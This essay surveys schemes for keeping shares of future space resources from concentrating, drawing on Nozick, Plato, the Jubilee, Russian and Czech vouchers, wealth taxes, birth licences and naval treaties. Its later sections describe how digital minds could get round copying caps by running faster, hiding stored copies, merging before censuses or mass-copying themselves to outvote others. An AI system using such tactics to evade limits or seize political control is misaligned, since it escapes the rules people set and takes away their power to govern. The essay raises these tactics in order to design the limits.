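The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied in 1977 that third parties do lose something, because great wealth gives its owner power over people who never agreed to the payments, including children not yet born. He also doubted that the spectators had approved the outcome. A fan who decides that a game is worth 25 cents has not considered whether to live in a society with one very rich man. Sales of galaxies would raise the same problem, since each seller gives up one small holding and none decides whether a single buyer should own most of the universe.

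Nozick also assumes that people receive their original shares with a full right to transfer them. If the designers hand out shares without that right, a ban on selling takes away no right the owners had. Nozick would answer that nobody is entitled to impose such a restriction on unowned resources, so the dispute is then over who may set the terms of the first division.

Inalienable shares, which owners may use but not sell, pledge or give away, also require less interference than a rule of equal wealth. Fans could still pay Chamberlain out of what their shares produce, and he could grow rich, but he couldn't acquire the shares themselves. Officials would have to keep looking for disguised sales, however, so Nozick's complaint about continual interference still partly applies.

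### The 2026 dispute over inalienable shares

The critic of the *AI 2040* epilogue would forbid people to trade their claims on space, and would also ban workarounds such as using a claim as security for a loan or leasing it for a thousand years. The critic argues that a second mansion adds little to the first, but a thousand galaxies could keep a mind running roughly a thousand times as long as one galaxy could. A person who sells a galaxy may therefore be selling most of the life they could have had. The scenario's supplement describes even a waiting period before sales as somewhat paternalistic.

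Existing law contains many restrictions of this kind. Americans cannot assign their Social Security benefits or most of their pension rights to someone else, and many countries ban the sale of organs. A spendthrift trust stops its beneficiary from signing away future payments. The critic also points out that nobody may sell themselves into slavery, even willingly. That comparison would not have persuaded Nozick, who believed a free system would allow such a contract. It also fits the sale of someone's last star, which would leave them with nothing, better than the sale of one of two galaxies, which would leave them enough for an extremely long life. It therefore supports an inalienable minimum more strongly than a ban on all sales.

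Goldstein and Salib defend trade, though in reply to MacAskill and Moorhouse rather than to this critic. They argue that trade moves resources to the users who value them most, whoever owned them first. An owner with no interest in a distant galaxy can sell it to someone who has plans for it, and both gain. They expect AI to make it cheaper to find partners, check quality and write reliable contracts, so more of these trades will happen and the initial division of resources will have less effect on how they are used.

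It would still affect who is rich. "Value" in this argument means willingness to pay, which depends on the buyer's wealth as well as how much they care. A poor community might care more than a rich one about a nearby star and still be outbid.

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubted there would be much to trade. Suppose two parties both want as many resources as possible, value each unit as much as the last, and don't care when they get it. If the stock is fixed, any exchange that helps one of them hurts the other, so the first division is final. Goldstein and Salib answer that specialisation and invention enlarge the stock. One civilisation might become expert in propulsion while another concentrates on turning matter into computers. By trading, they could reach more of the universe and use it better than either could alone. Even parties that don't care about timing would gain, because the expansion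 of the universe carries more matter out of reach every year. A much less advanced civilisation can also take part, by concentrating on the work where its disadvantage is smallest.

This is a good answer to MacAskill and Moorhouse, but it doesn't show that people must be free to sell their shares. The two civilisations exchange engines, designs and computing services, and an inalienability rule would still allow all of that trade. The rule causes harm when a project needs several neighbours' systems at once, because none of them may sell. The critic expects little waste, because almost any owner could at least mine their share and send the output home.

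The ban is also easiest to get round through sales of output. Selling next year's energy is ordinary trade, but an owner who sells all the energy for the next million years, with payment in advance, has in effect sold the share. A workable ban therefore has to limit how far ahead owners may commit their output, and a strict limit would make it hard to finance anything that takes a long time to build.

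Distance makes such contracts difficult anyway. Forethought gives the example of a man on Earth who agrees to spend resources on something his partner in the Andromeda galaxy wants, in return for a favour there. He might not learn for two million years that the partner cheated. To solve this, Forethought proposes the nightwatchman, a superintelligent AI that would travel with every colony and enforce a short list of universal rules. People in different star systems could ask it to make their agreements binding. If distant sales depended on this service, the nightwatchman could block many of them by declining to enforce them.

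### What happened to the post-Soviet vouchers

The critic compares tradable claims to the vouchers that Russia gave its citizens in the 1990s. According to the critic, ordinary Russians sold their shares of state companies cheaply, and control passed to a few people within a decade. Economists have confirmed that control became concentrated, but they attribute less of this to the sale of vouchers than the critic does.

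From October 1992, the Russian government gave almost every citizen a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. Holders could sell it for cash, exchange it for shares at auction or put it into an investment fund. Prices were low. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who helped to design the programme, calculated in *Privatizing Russia* (1995) that the auction prices valued all of Russian industry at less than $12 billion, about as much as one large American food company. Many families had just lost their savings to inflation and needed the cash. The vouchers were also due to expire in 1994, so holders couldn't wait for better information.

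However, the public auctions covered only part of the shares. Most firms chose an option that let their own managers and workers buy 51% of the voting stock on favourable terms, and managers often gained control by buying out or pressuring their employees. Then, in 1995, the government borrowed money from a few banks against its stakes in some of the most valuable companies, including the oil producer Yukos and the metals giant Norilsk Nickel. It did not repay the loans, and the banks or their associates obtained the stakes in auctions that they largely controlled. These deals did not involve citizens selling their vouchers. Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky's *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (2005) found that 22 business groups controlled about 40% of sales and employment in the industries it covered.

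*Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (Black, Kraakman and Tarassova, 2000) puts much of the blame on self-dealing. The people who controlled a company could sell its products cheaply to firms they owned, leaving other shareholders with worthless stock. A ban on selling shares would not have prevented this, and it would have trapped small owners in companies that managers were looting.

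The Czech programme gives a more direct test of inalienability. In 1992 Czech adults could buy a book of 1,000 investment points for about a week's wages. They could not sell the points, but they could assign them to an investment fund, and some funds promised to pay back ten times the price of the book. In the first round, citizens assigned roughly 70% of the points to funds, several of which belonged to large banks. This concentrated control almost from the start, although nobody had sold a point. Insiders then stripped assets from many of the companies, a practice that Czechs called tunnelling. An inalienable share of a galaxy could be exploited in the same way if its owner could hand all the decisions about it to a manager.

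### Plato's 5,040 lots

Plato tried to close most of these gaps in the *Laws*, his plan for an imaginary colony on Crete. The founders divide the land into 5,040 household lots, which no one may buy or sell, and officials record the owners on cypress tablets kept in the temples. Plato chose 5,040 because it has 59 divisors apart from itself, including every number from 1 to 10, which makes it easy to divide the citizens into groups for war, taxes or administration. Each lot has one part near the city and another near the frontier, and lots with poor soil are larger.

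A holder leaves the lot to one son, so inheritance never splits it. Daughters marry into other households without dowries, and childless citizens adopt the remaining sons. The single-heir rule prevents a problem that can arise over several generations when land cannot be sold. When the US government held Native American land in trust, ordinary inheritance rules divided each plot among more and more heirs. In *Hodel v. Irving* (1987), the Supreme Court described a 40-acre tract with 439 owners, a third of whom received less than five cents a year in rent.

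Plato also limited other kinds of wealth. Citizens could own movable property worth up to four times the value of a lot and had to surrender anything above that. An informer who exposed hidden wealth received half of the excess. The colony banned lending at interest and private holdings of gold and silver, so a thrifty household could accumulate little and had few ways to put a neighbour in its debt. Plato also wanted to keep the number of households fixed, although Aristotle complained that he had not properly limited births.

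The plan shows how much a community may have to control if it wants equal shares to last. Aristotle's account of Sparta in the *Politics* suggests that land becomes concentrated when the rules are less complete. Spartan custom made it disgraceful to buy or sell land but allowed owners to give it away or leave it to anyone they liked. The land passed to a few families through bequests and large dowries, and Aristotle reports that women owned nearly two-fifths of it. Many men became too poor to pay for the communal meals on which citizenship depended, and the number of citizens fell below a thousand.

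### The Jubilee

Leviticus 25 allows land to be sold but reverses the sales every fiftieth year, the Jubilee. Farmland then returns to the family that originally held it, and Israelites who have sold themselves into service go free. The stated reason is that the land belongs to God and the Israelites live on it as tenants. The price of a field depends on the number of harvests left before the Jubilee, so the buyer is in effect leasing it. A relative of the seller may buy the land back earlier.

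If two families started equal and one gained on the other by one percentage point a year, that family would hold about 62% of their combined land after fifty years and then fall back to half. Its share would never reach 99%, however many times the cycle repeated. But the rule covers only some property. A house in a walled town becomes the buyer's for good if the seller doesn't redeem it within a year, so a successful family could keep its gains by buying such houses.

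Historians do not know whether anyone ever carried out a Jubilee. The Hebrew Bible contains the law and a few possible allusions to it, but no account of an actual Jubilee. Isaiah condemns people who add house to house and field to field, which suggests that land was becoming concentrated whatever the law required. The Talmud, compiled many centuries later, says that the Jubilee lapsed when the tribes east of the Jordan went into exile, because it applied only while all the tribes lived on their land.

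Babylonian kings certainly issued similar orders. Surviving edicts from the second millennium BCE cancel certain debts, and some rulers also reversed sales of land that families had made under hardship. These releases show that such a policy was workable at the time, but they came irregularly, when a king decided to issue them. When the date is fixed, people can prepare for it. Deuteronomy orders debts to be cancelled every seventh year, and according to the Mishnah, an early collection of Jewish law, people stopped lending as that year approached. The sage Hillel responded in about the first century BCE with the prosbul, a declaration before a court that allowed lenders to collect their debts despite the cancellation.

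### Waiting periods, leases and holding limits

A waiting period protects owners from selling their shares before they know what they are worth. It would have helped Russians who had to decide within two years what a voucher was worth. It does less to limit selection, because thrifty communities can save during the wait and start buying on the first day. They may also arrange purchases during the wait by lending owners money in return for a promise to hand over their shares later.

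The United States tried a waiting period in 1887, when Congress began dividing tribal reservations into individual plots. Owners were barred from selling for 25 years, but in 1906 Congress let officials end the restriction early for people they judged competent. By 1934 Native American landholdings had fallen from 138 million acres to 48 million. The government sold much of this land as "surplus", but individual owners lost roughly 27 million acres through sales, unpaid taxes and fraud. Congress did better with Alaska Natives, giving them land in 1971 through corporations whose shares they could not sell for 20 years. As the deadline approached, many shareholders feared losing control of the land, and in 1988 Congress extended the ban indefinitely unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it.

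Leases let someone else use a resource for a fixed time while the owner keeps the title. They make large projects possible without a permanent transfer, but a tenant who has built a city will press hard to stay. China sells rights to use residential land for up to 70 years, and its 2007 property law provides for automatic renewal. A lease could also become permanent in practice if a community signed a series of short leases with the same tenant, or agreed to a penalty for non-renewal so large that it would never take the land back.

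A holding limit allows trade until one owner reaches a maximum, such as 5% of all star systems. It targets concentration directly and leaves small owners free to sell to each other. Its weakness is that the authorities must decide who counts as one owner. Livy reports that the Roman politician Licinius Stolo sponsored a law limiting holdings of public land to 500 iugera, about 125 hectares, and was later fined for breaking it. He held 1,000 iugera and had legally emancipated his son so that the two of them counted as separate owners. A digital mind could try the same thing by making a thousand copies of itself and having each one buy up to the limit.

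### Recurrent taxes

Taxes can limit the effects of trade without forbidding any sale. Suppose the two communities growing at 3% and 2% pay an annual tax on their wealth at the same rate, and the authorities split the proceeds equally between them. If both communities save what they receive and the tax doesn't alter their growth rates, the faster-growing community's share levels off below 100%.

| Annual tax on wealth | Faster community's long-run share |
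|---|---|
| None | Approaches 100% |
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 71% |
| 5% | 55% |

A modest tax therefore makes a large difference to the final outcome, even without higher rates for the rich. Progressive rates can stop the concentration in another way. Sarte (1997), in *Progressive taxation and income inequality in dynamic competitive equilibrium*, showed that people with different degrees of patience can all keep an income from capital if tax rates rise with income. Suppose capital earns 5% before tax. A household that discounts the future at 2% stops accumulating when it reaches the bracket that takes 60% of the return, and one that discounts at 3% stops at the 40% bracket. Sarte also found that a more progressive tax can go with more income inequality.

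Some economists oppose any tax on accumulation. Teles and Garcia (2017) argue in *Why wealth should not be taxed* that workers lose from such a tax even if one person owns all the wealth and that person's welfare is given no weight. The usual reason is that the tax reduces investment, which lowers wages. This argument is much weaker if AI has already replaced human labour, because few wages are left to protect.

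The timing of the tax also matters. In *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, the legal scholar Daniel Hemel (2024) contrasts two imaginary moments. Before anyone has saved or grown unequal, a well-known economic theorem implies that the best tax on capital is zero. After everyone has finished saving, a tax can no longer discourage saving, so the best tax is no longer zero. Real governments are always somewhere in between. If the people who divide up space promise never to tax it, a later government that faces huge fortunes will have a strong reason to break the promise, and owners who expect this may save less or hide what they have.

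Trammell thinks a steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality after full automation, unless the rich become far more generous than they have ever been. He adds that the tax would have to be global. Otherwise, owners could move their wealth somewhere that didn't tax it, and a settlement many light-years away would be harder to audit than any tax haven on Earth. Owners can also understate the value of assets that are rarely sold, and a share that can't be sold has no market price to check their valuation against.

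The tax also needs a rule for paying out the proceeds. Paying an equal sum to each living person rewards growth, as dividing later rounds of territory by headcount does, while paying an equal sum for each original share avoids this. Voting also rewards growth, and Goldstein and Salib warn that AI voters who can reproduce easily might break a democratic system. A community that could copy itself fast enough might outvote the others and set the tax in its own favour.

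## Limits on population and copying

Plato's plan for 5,040 indivisible lots needed exactly one heir for each lot. Plato assumed that childless marriages would roughly balance large families, but Aristotle thought this left the matter largely to luck. In the second book of the *Politics*, Aristotle argued that a lawgiver who fixes the amount of property must also fix the number of children. In the cities he knew, parents divided their property among their children, so even in a large family everyone inherited something. If lots can't be divided, the extra children get nothing. Aristotle expected poverty to lead them to crime and revolution, and he thought people would be bound to break the law if there were too many children for the property. He wanted the lawgiver to calculate a limit on births from the rates of child mortality and infertility.

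The criticism was a little unfair, since the *Laws* allows officials to encourage or discourage births and to send surplus citizens to found colonies. But colonies need unclaimed land, and none is left once every star system has an owner. Fixed shares may therefore also need a growth cap, and the oldest kind is a limit on population.

### Why voluntary restraint selects against itself

The physicist Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, argued in *The Next Million Years* (1952) that a government could not limit births for long just by asking people to have fewer children. People differ in how much they want children, and those who want them most will ignore the request and have larger families. If their children take after them, each generation will contain more people who want many children.

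Darwin (1953) replied to a critic in *Comments on General Osborn's Address*, explaining why he thought contraception would start this process. In the past, sexual desire produced enough births to keep the species going, so a direct wish for children mattered less. Once people can have sex without having children, selection favours those who want children for their own sake. He expected this change to take thousands of years, but thought religion could have an effect sooner. He correctly predicted a cheap contraceptive pill and thought its most conspicuous result would be to strengthen any creed that forbade it, because believers would have the largest families and most of their children would keep the faith.

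The ecologist Garrett Hardin generalised the argument in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968). If a society relies on conscience to protect a shared resource, the people who restrain themselves are outcompeted by those who don't, and conscience becomes rarer. "Discriminating Altruisms" (Hardin, 1982) illustrates this with an imaginary species that God created purely altruistic. Sooner or later a mutation produces a less altruistic individual, which benefits from the others' help and leaves more descendants. Hardin's remedy for overpopulation was coercion that most of the people affected had agreed to.

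Hardin also argued that if each family had to live on its own resources, parents who had more children than they could feed would leave fewer survivors, and the public would have no reason to intervene. Proposals for fixed shares might satisfy this condition. In his view, the problem arises when everyone who is born has an equal right to a common stock.

Darwin doubted that coercion would last either. According to Time's *Million-Year Prophecy*, a review of his book, he thought only a strong world government could limit the population, and that no such government would survive more than a few centuries. Once it weakened, dissident groups would use their birth rates as a weapon.

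### The evidence on family size

The argument works only if children resemble their parents in how many children they have, whether through genes or upbringing, and if the resemblance lasts for many generations. Suppose 1% of a population belongs to a group with four children per couple, while other couples have two. If all the children stay in the group, it doubles every generation and makes up half the population in about 200 years. If half of them leave and adopt the majority's habits, the group doesn't grow.

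In rich countries, the resemblance between parents' and children's family sizes is real but weak. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* found that each additional sibling is associated with about 4% higher fertility, or 3% after adjusting for factors such as education. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites an estimate that genes account for about 15% of the variation in fertility. According to *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*, researchers think genes act mainly through people's inclination to have children, and much less through their physical ability to conceive. Darwin's argument also relies on genes influencing this inclination.

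Even weak inheritance could matter over centuries. A standard formula from genetics gives a rough idea of how fast average family size would rise if nothing else changed:

change per generation = heritable share × (variance of family size ÷ average family size)

If the heritable share is 0.15, the average is two children and the variance is 1.5, the average rises by about 0.11 children per generation. At that rate, the average would rise by one child in about nine generations.

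Culture can change much faster than that. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a model by Kolk and colleagues in which 80% of people start with a latent preference for small families. Small families spread at first, but if children copy their parents faithfully, large ones eventually take over. Low fertility lasts only if new ways of life that favour small families keep appearing.

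Darwin was writing during the post-war baby boom, and fertility has since fallen in almost every country. Recoveries have often been brief. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) reports that fertility in Japan rose for a while after 2006 but was almost back to its starting level by 2021. In the United States, it rose towards replacement level before 2006, then fell for most of the next fifteen years. Darwin's forecast was about thousands of years, so seventy years is too short to test it. His point about religion has held up better, at least for some groups. The Amish have large families, keep most of their children in the church and gain very few converts. They numbered fewer than 10,000 in the early twentieth century and number about 400,000 today, which is still only about one American in 850.

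### Quotas and tradable birth licences

The simplest compulsory limit gives everyone the same quota of children, and nobody may sell their quota. Because a quota is only a ceiling, it doesn't stop communities from shrinking. Suppose the quota is 2.1 children per woman, roughly enough to keep a population constant. If one community uses its full quota and another averages 1.3, the second shrinks to 9% of its original size in five generations, so the first gains a larger share of the population without growing.

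A lifetime quota also assumes that people die. If nobody died and each person could create one other, a community of a million could grow to two million after one generation and three million after two. If each person could create two others, every new generation could be twice as large as the last.

In 1964 the economist Kenneth Boulding proposed making the quota tradable, though he admitted that people laughed at the suggestion. Each girl would receive certificates for about 2.2 children, divided into units of a tenth of a child, and a woman would need ten units for each legal birth. Boulding expected the rich and people especially fond of children to buy units from the poor, nuns and others who wanted fewer children. He thought this would reduce inequality, because the rich would spend their money on children and the poor would earn money by selling units.

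Later writers added details. The sociologist David Heer wanted the government to buy certificates to offset illegal births, and to pay interest to people under 35 who lent it their certificates, which would encourage them to have children later. A mother whose child died before age 18 would receive enough certificates to have another.

*Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements* (de la Croix and Gosseries, 2006) argues that Boulding was only partly right about who would gain. In their model, parents decide how many children to have and how much to spend on educating each one. Raising a child takes time, and high earners lose more income by giving up that time, so the rich have fewer children to begin with. The price of a licence determines who pays whom. Suppose each couple receives two licences. At a low price, a poor couple might still want three children and a rich couple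 one, so the poor couple buys a licence from the rich one. At a high price, the poor couple might have one child and the rich couple three, so the rich couple buys a licence from the poor one.

Strict limits, which make licences expensive, are therefore more likely to produce the result Boulding wanted. Mild limits are easier to introduce, but trade under them tends to transfer money from poor to rich. De la Croix and Gosseries simulated a market between countries in which the average number of children per person was 1.38 before the limit. Trade widened the income gap between rich and poor countries when the target was 1.2 and narrowed it when the target was 1. In both cases poor countries gained more overall, because they cut their birth rates most and had more time for paid work. All the gains were well under 1% of GDP. The model compares incomes, not wellbeing, so a poor couple that sells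 a licence can appear better off even if they wanted another child.

They also considered giving each country licences in proportion to its existing birth rate, which raised poor countries' gains by about half. This rule would be perverse as a remedy for expansionist selection, because it would give the largest quotas to the communities that were already growing fastest.

Trade weakens the remedy too, because it lets each community's share of the population change even though the total number of births stays fixed. A community that wants to grow can buy licences from its neighbours, and when the extra daughters grow up, each receives licences of her own. If such a community started with 1% of the population and its members had 50% more children than other people, it would make up half the population after about 11 generations. The cost of the licences would slow its growth, especially as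 its purchases raised the price. To keep the shares constant, the designers could give each community a fixed number of licences and forbid sales between communities. They would then have to decide whether people who move to another community take their licences with them.

### Endowments and shared holdings

A rule could instead require parents to provide for their children in advance. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a biochemical reactor. If some did this without the means to support the babies, they would soon bankrupt the welfare system. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that such a society might introduce reproductive quotas, or require prospective parents to post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs.

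If every member must have an endowment of a given size, a community can't have more members than its total wealth divided by that amount. In the long run, its population can grow no faster than its wealth. This prevents a community from growing by letting its members become poorer, but one that saves more than its neighbours can still outgrow them. An endowment that covers only basic needs might make a human couple hesitate to have a child, but it would hardly limit the copying of digital minds if each cost a few cents a day to run.

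A weaker rule lets parents have as many children as they like but gives the children no claim beyond their parents' holding. This comes close to meeting Hardin's condition for leaving family size unregulated. If holdings are also inalienable, a community's population can't exceed the number its own territory can support.

That number may still be very large. Suppose one community holds 1% of all resources and its members live at subsistence, while everyone else uses a thousand times as much per person. The community then has ten times as many members as the rest of the world combined. It has taken no territory from anyone, yet it would win any vote in which each person counted equally. Its neighbours would also have to withhold help from billions of people living in poverty, because regular aid would allow further growth.

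### China's one-child policy

China introduced the best-known population cap, its one-child policy, nationwide in 1980 and abandoned it at the end of 2015. The name is misleading because the rules varied from place to place. From the mid-1980s, many provinces allowed rural couples a second child if their first was a girl. By the late 1990s, only about a third of the population lived under a strict one-child rule. If every couple had had as many children as the rules allowed, the average would have been about 1.5 children per couple.

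Most of the country's 55 recognised ethnic minorities had looser limits, often two children in cities and three in the countryside. Their share of the population rose from 6.7% in 1982 to 8.9% in 2020. Higher birth rates explain part of this increase, but many people also changed their official ethnicity. The number of registered Manchus more than doubled between 1982 and 1990, a far larger rise than births alone could have produced. Minority status brought other benefits, such as easier university admission, so the looser birth limits were only one possible motive.

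The authorities could also withdraw these concessions. In 2017 Xinjiang replaced its separate limits for Han Chinese and minorities with one set for everyone, and officials began enforcing the limits much more harshly against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. The region's birth rate fell by almost half in two years.

Researchers disagree about how many births the policy prevented nationally. The government has credited its birth limits with preventing 400 million. But fertility had already fallen from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to under three in 1979, during an earlier campaign for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children. In 2013 the sociologist Wang Feng and two colleagues called the official figure a myth and argued that economic development would have reduced births further anyway. The demographer Daniel Goodkind replied in 2017 that China would have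 had 360 to 520 million more people in 2015 without its birth limits, judging by the experience of other countries. His estimate includes the effect of the 1970s campaign, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the one-child rule.

Births rose briefly after China relaxed its limit, then fell from 17.9 million in 2016 to 9 million in 2023. By then most couples wanted so few children that a limit made little difference to them. Such a cap mainly affects the minority who still want large families, the people Darwin expected to multiply.

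### The Familiants Laws

In 1726 and 1727 the Habsburg emperor Charles VI issued the Familiants Laws, which limited the number of Jewish families who could legally live in Bohemia to 8,541 and in Moravia to 5,106. Their purpose was to stop the Jewish population from growing. Each head of a family held a numbered place, which only one son, normally the eldest, could inherit. A son without a place could not legally marry. Plato had proposed much the same rule, but for all his citizens.

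Younger sons could stay single, leave, or try to get a place from a family without an heir. Many moved to Hungary, which had no such limit. Others married in secret religious ceremonies, and the state treated their children as illegitimate. The laws remained in force until the revolution of 1848.

The Jewish population of Bohemia grew from about 30,000 in the middle of the eighteenth century to about 75,000 in 1849, although the number of places hardly changed. The authorities had limited the number of legal families, not people, and secret marriages created families that did not appear in the count. The cap caused great hardship and pushed some of the growth to Hungary, but it did not prevent growth in Bohemia.

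### How fast digital minds could use up their share

Darwin's argument applies far better to digital minds than to humans. People resemble their parents only slightly in how many children they have, but an exact copy of a digital mind fully inherits the original's wish to make copies.

A population that doubles 30 times becomes about a billion times as large. A community of digital minds that starts with a billion times the resources it needs will therefore exhaust them in 30 years if it doubles every year, or in a month if it doubles every day.

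New territory would postpone the limit only briefly. Since nothing travels faster than light, settlers who leave Earth can have reached, after t years, at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years. Its volume grows with the cube of time:

V(t) ≤ (4/3)πt³ cubic light-years

If settlers advance at the speed of light and resources are spread evenly, the volume they have settled grows at a rate of 3/t. Between year 1,000 and year 2,000 of the expansion, it grows eightfold, enough for three doublings of the population. The population can therefore grow by at most 1% a year in year 300 and 0.1% a year in year 3,000 without reducing the resources available to each person. Without a cap, a population that kept doubling would eventually fall to the subsistence incomes that Bostrom feared.

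Welfare payments would run out even sooner. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income that includes digital minds on equal terms. Rapid copying would soon force the equal payment below what a human needs to survive. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude that a universal safety net would require limits on digital reproduction in the short run, whereas human reproduction would become a problem only in the very long run.

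Another reason they give for regulation is that a company making minds for profit may lack the affection that usually protects children. Requiring the minds' consent would not be enough, because if employers wanted compliant workers, one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited workforce.

### What a copying cap must count

Under a cap on the number of running copies, a community could still make each copy faster. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to think at least thousands of times as fast as humans if they have enough hardware. A community limited to a million minds could run each one a thousand times faster and get roughly the work of a billion. It could also keep deleting its minds and replacing them with newer editions. To prevent this, the authorities would have to limit the number of new copies each year as well as the number running at once.

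Stored copies use almost no energy, but they can start work as soon as hardware is available. If they don't count towards the cap, a community can store billions of them and start them all on the day the cap lapses. If they count in full, a mind that keeps three backups in case of accidents takes up four places under the cap. The authorities could register backups and allow only one copy from each set to run at a time.

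Slowed minds pose the opposite problem to fast ones, because a community could use them to inflate its headcount. On hardware that can run a million minds at full speed, it could run a billion at a thousandth of that speed. If votes or benefits depend on headcount, its claim would grow a thousandfold with few extra resources. Counting subjective time (the number of minds multiplied by their speed) would remove this advantage. Minds might also merge before a census to lower the count, then separate afterwards. Averaging the count over the whole year would deal with that, but not with a million minds that merged permanently and kept all their combined abilities.

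A limit on computing power would cover extra copies, higher speeds and mergers, and inspectors would not have to decide where one mind ends and another begins. However, better software allows the same hardware to support more minds. If efficiency doubled ten times, a community could run about a thousand times as many minds without exceeding its limit, so the authorities would have to keep lowering it. The limit would also restrict weather forecasts, engineering and every other use of computers, and so limit economic growth. Under any kind of cap, inspectors would still have to find hidden copies.

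### Clones and votes

Communities have less reason to make copies if the copies bring no extra votes or resources. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a person who makes copies of themselves might have to share their voting power with them. If a voter makes three copies, each of the four has a quarter of a vote. The same rule could apply to territory. Under this rule, nobody has to decide when two copies have become different people, because their combined share stays the same however much they diverge.

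But after ten doublings, the original and its copies would each have 1/1,024 of a vote, even if they had all lived separate lives for centuries, while a neighbour who had never made a copy would still have a whole vote.

Bostrom and Shulman think that closely related copies might hold some rights and responsibilities jointly, including intellectual property and reputation. They also suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to remove the incentive to make them. They accept that this could mean treating two minds of equal moral status differently.

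A community could also get around a rule about copies by designing new minds that are not copies of anyone but share all its aims. Extending the rule to every new mind would prevent this, but it would then cover human children too. A limit on the rate of reproduction would be easier to apply to everyone, because humans would rarely reach it.

Goldstein and Salib list several ways to stop people from winning elections simply by paying to run more AI voters:

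- Deny the vote to AIs that only carry out a particular person's wishes, since they would duplicate that person's vote.
- Limit AIs' combined vote to a fraction of the total.
- Limit how fast AIs may reproduce.
- Require new AIs to have randomly varied political views, or to hold basic liberal values.

They don't choose among these options, partly because the right choice depends on whether AIs have wellbeing that matters morally. A limit on AIs' combined vote would protect humans, but it would not protect one AI community from another. The community that copied itself fastest would end up with almost all the votes reserved for AIs. Random variation among the copies would make copying less useful for winning elections, because a creator could not rely on the new voters' support.

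Goldstein and Salib would put many of these rules into a constitution so that an ordinary majority could not repeal them. They expect all sides to prefer such rules if a race to create voters would be costly, uncertain and likely to destroy the benefits of democracy. A community that was confident of winning might not agree. The rules would also have to be adopted early, because a community with 1% of the votes would pass two-thirds after doubling only eight times, which is enough to amend many constitutions.

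## Limits on economic growth and the speed of expansion

A community under a population cap can still grow richer, so some proposals limit output, resource use or travel speed instead.

### Equal growth for rival economies

In *AI 2040*, AI workers make economies grow so fast that a small difference between two countries' growth rates soon becomes dangerous. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. If they start equal, the ratio between them after ten years is:

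(2.5 / 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3

By then China's economy would be about 1,000 times its original size and America's about 9,500 times. China would be richer than any country has ever been, but the United States could easily overpower it. Fear of this outcome could start an arms race long before the gap became large.

The scenario's remedy is to confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that the United States, China and the other participating countries all monitor. Inspectors can watch a few dense industrial areas much more easily than millions of ordinary businesses. The zones are also meant to stop people from turning new medical technology into biological weapons.

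Production of robots and AI chips may grow no more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States is allowed 80 million robots, and demand exceeds that limit by so much that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. The two countries also raise the permitted level of AI capability at the same time and at the same rate. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it did. Even with these limits, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, expects the economy to double roughly every year, according to a summary of an interview with him (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

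A common ceiling does not guarantee equal growth. Suppose two countries start with equal stocks of robots under a ceiling that lets each quadruple its stock every year. If one does so and the other only doubles its stock, the first will have 1,024 times as many robots as the second after ten years. To prevent this, the agreement would have to fix the ratio between their stocks, and negotiators would have to choose that ratio. Equal limits per person would give China about four times as many robots as the United States. Limits based on existing stocks would favour whichever country had built the most before the talks, and China already has several times as many industrial robots as the United States.

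### The naval ratios of 1922

Governments have tried a fixed ratio before, though for warships rather than whole economies. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to end an expensive building race. It limited the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of roughly 5:5:3:1.7:1.7. The signatories scrapped dozens of ships and agreed to build almost no new capital ships for ten years.

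These limits largely held while the treaty was in force, but competition moved to other kinds of ship. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but a country could build as many as it liked. All five navies were soon building cruisers at or near the maximum size, and some secretly exceeded it. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on a cruiser limit. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 restricted the number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but France and Italy did not accept those limits. Countries under a cap on robots and chips could shift their efforts in the same way, for instance into software that gets more work out of each machine.

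Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage under the Washington Naval Treaty but got 60%, along with a promise that the United States and Britain would not build new fortifications at most of their western Pacific bases. Many Japanese officers considered the ratio humiliating and dangerous. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty expired two years later.

Yet the ratio probably gave Japan a stronger relative position than an open race would have, because the American economy was several times larger. In 1940 Congress authorised a 70% expansion of the US Navy, which Japan could not match. A fixed ratio can therefore protect the side with less capacity to grow, but that side may still reject it if its leaders care more about equal status than relative strength, or hope to win a war before the other side outbuilds them.

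### Using only one eighth of the Solar System

A limit can also apply to everyone's combined use of a resource. In 2019 the astrophysicist Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan proposed that, while economic growth remains exponential, humanity should use no more than one eighth of the Solar System's exploitable materials and leave the rest as wilderness. They thought it would be a long time before this limit caused hardship, since one eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times the Earth's known reserves of iron ore.

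Elvis and Milligan set the limit as early as one eighth because exponential growth consumes most of a resource near the end. At 3.5% a year, use doubles about every 20 years. They estimated that people would need around 400 years to use the first eighth, but only about 60 more to use the rest, as the total doubled to a quarter, a half and then everything. They argued that people are bad at judging this kind of growth and tend to notice a limit only when it is close. They pointed to population growth and climate change as problems that are hard to control once they are well advanced. Stopping at one eighth would leave 60 years to move to an economy that no longer needs more raw material every year.

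The faster use grows, the shorter the warning. If use doubled every year, as output roughly does in Kokotajlo's forecast, people would use up the last seven eighths of the total in three years. To get 60 years' warning at that rate, they would have to stop after using about a billionth of a billionth of the total.

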